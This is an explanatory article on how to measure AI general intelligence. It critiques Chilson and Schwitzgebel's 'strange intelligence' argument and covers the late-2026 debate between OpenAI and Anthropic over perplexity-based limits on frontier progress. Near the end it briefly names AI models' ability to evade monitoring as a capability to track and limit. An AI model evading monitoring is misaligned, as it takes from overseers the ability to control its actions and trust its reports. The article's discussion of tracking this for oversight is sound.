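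They also object to using humans as the standard for general intelligence. Apes can probably solve many kinds of problems too, so it is unclear why the standard should be humans rather than apes. Humans also fail at almost everything in the deep sea or in space, and they use echoes badly compared with dolphins.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar" intelligence of people. One absurd mistake is therefore weak evidence against an AI system's general intelligence, just as a high IQ score is weak evidence for it. An image-recognition program may take a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do, and critics conclude that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which fool people in ways that might look ridiculous to another kind of mind.

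Some comparisons come out the same on every plausible formula. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten areas, so changing the weights can change the size of the gap but can't put GPT-4 ahead. If a machine ever met Bostrom's definition, it would rank above people on nearly every reasonable list of tasks, and the choice of weights would matter little.

A single number can also be useful if it predicts results that were not used to calculate it. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI's index can score a model from any subset of its tests. If a score based on half the tests predicts performance on the other half, it reflects something real about the models. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly allow for this, since they say that a single number loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities are only weakly correlated. Experiments are needed to measure how weak the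 correlations are, and the results may differ between a group of similar language models and a group that includes language models, people and mice.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to remain better than AI at some things as long as the two are built differently. This is the least convincing part of their case. Different designs are a good reason to expect different strengths and weaknesses, but if all of a machine's abilities improved enough, even its weakest could be above the human level. GPT-4 scored zero in four of the ten areas, and GPT-5 in only one.

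### Perplexity as a yardstick

The choice of measure now matters for policy. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). About a week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies should measure progress by comparing their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

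Language models start with a stage called pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values of both are better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

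OpenAI measures loss on some of its own code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open problems in mathematics when it fell to about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that companies agree not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they can better understand and monitor AI.

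Perplexity has an exact definition and doesn't require anyone to choose a list of tasks. But it is a proxy for intelligence, and nobody knows in advance what a given value will mean in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. Perplexity also doesn't measure how far a model exceeds people, because nobody would judge a person's intelligence by how well they guess the next token in a company's code.

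Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability.

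| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different capabilities. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below o1 and o3, so perplexity doesn't rank these models correctly.

Kaplan also objects that companies could change a model's measured perplexity by adjusting how they train it or how they format the test. Kaplan's last objection is that a limit would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as the capability of the best such models. If that also holds for the leading companies' models, a limit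 on perplexity could slow progress by about half at most.

Comparing different companies' models is difficult too, because each company uses its own code and its own way of dividing text into tokens. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one eighth. The first treats the word as one token, so its loss is 2.08. The second divides it into three tokens and gives each a probability of one half, so its loss per token is 0.69, although it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that this would make Anthropic's models look closer to a fixed limit than OpenAI's. Measuring loss per character on the same text would correct for the difference in tokens.

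The two companies disagree less than it may seem, because Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring overall capability still requires a weighted index. The other two can each have their own limit, so nobody has to weigh skill at evading monitoring against research speed.
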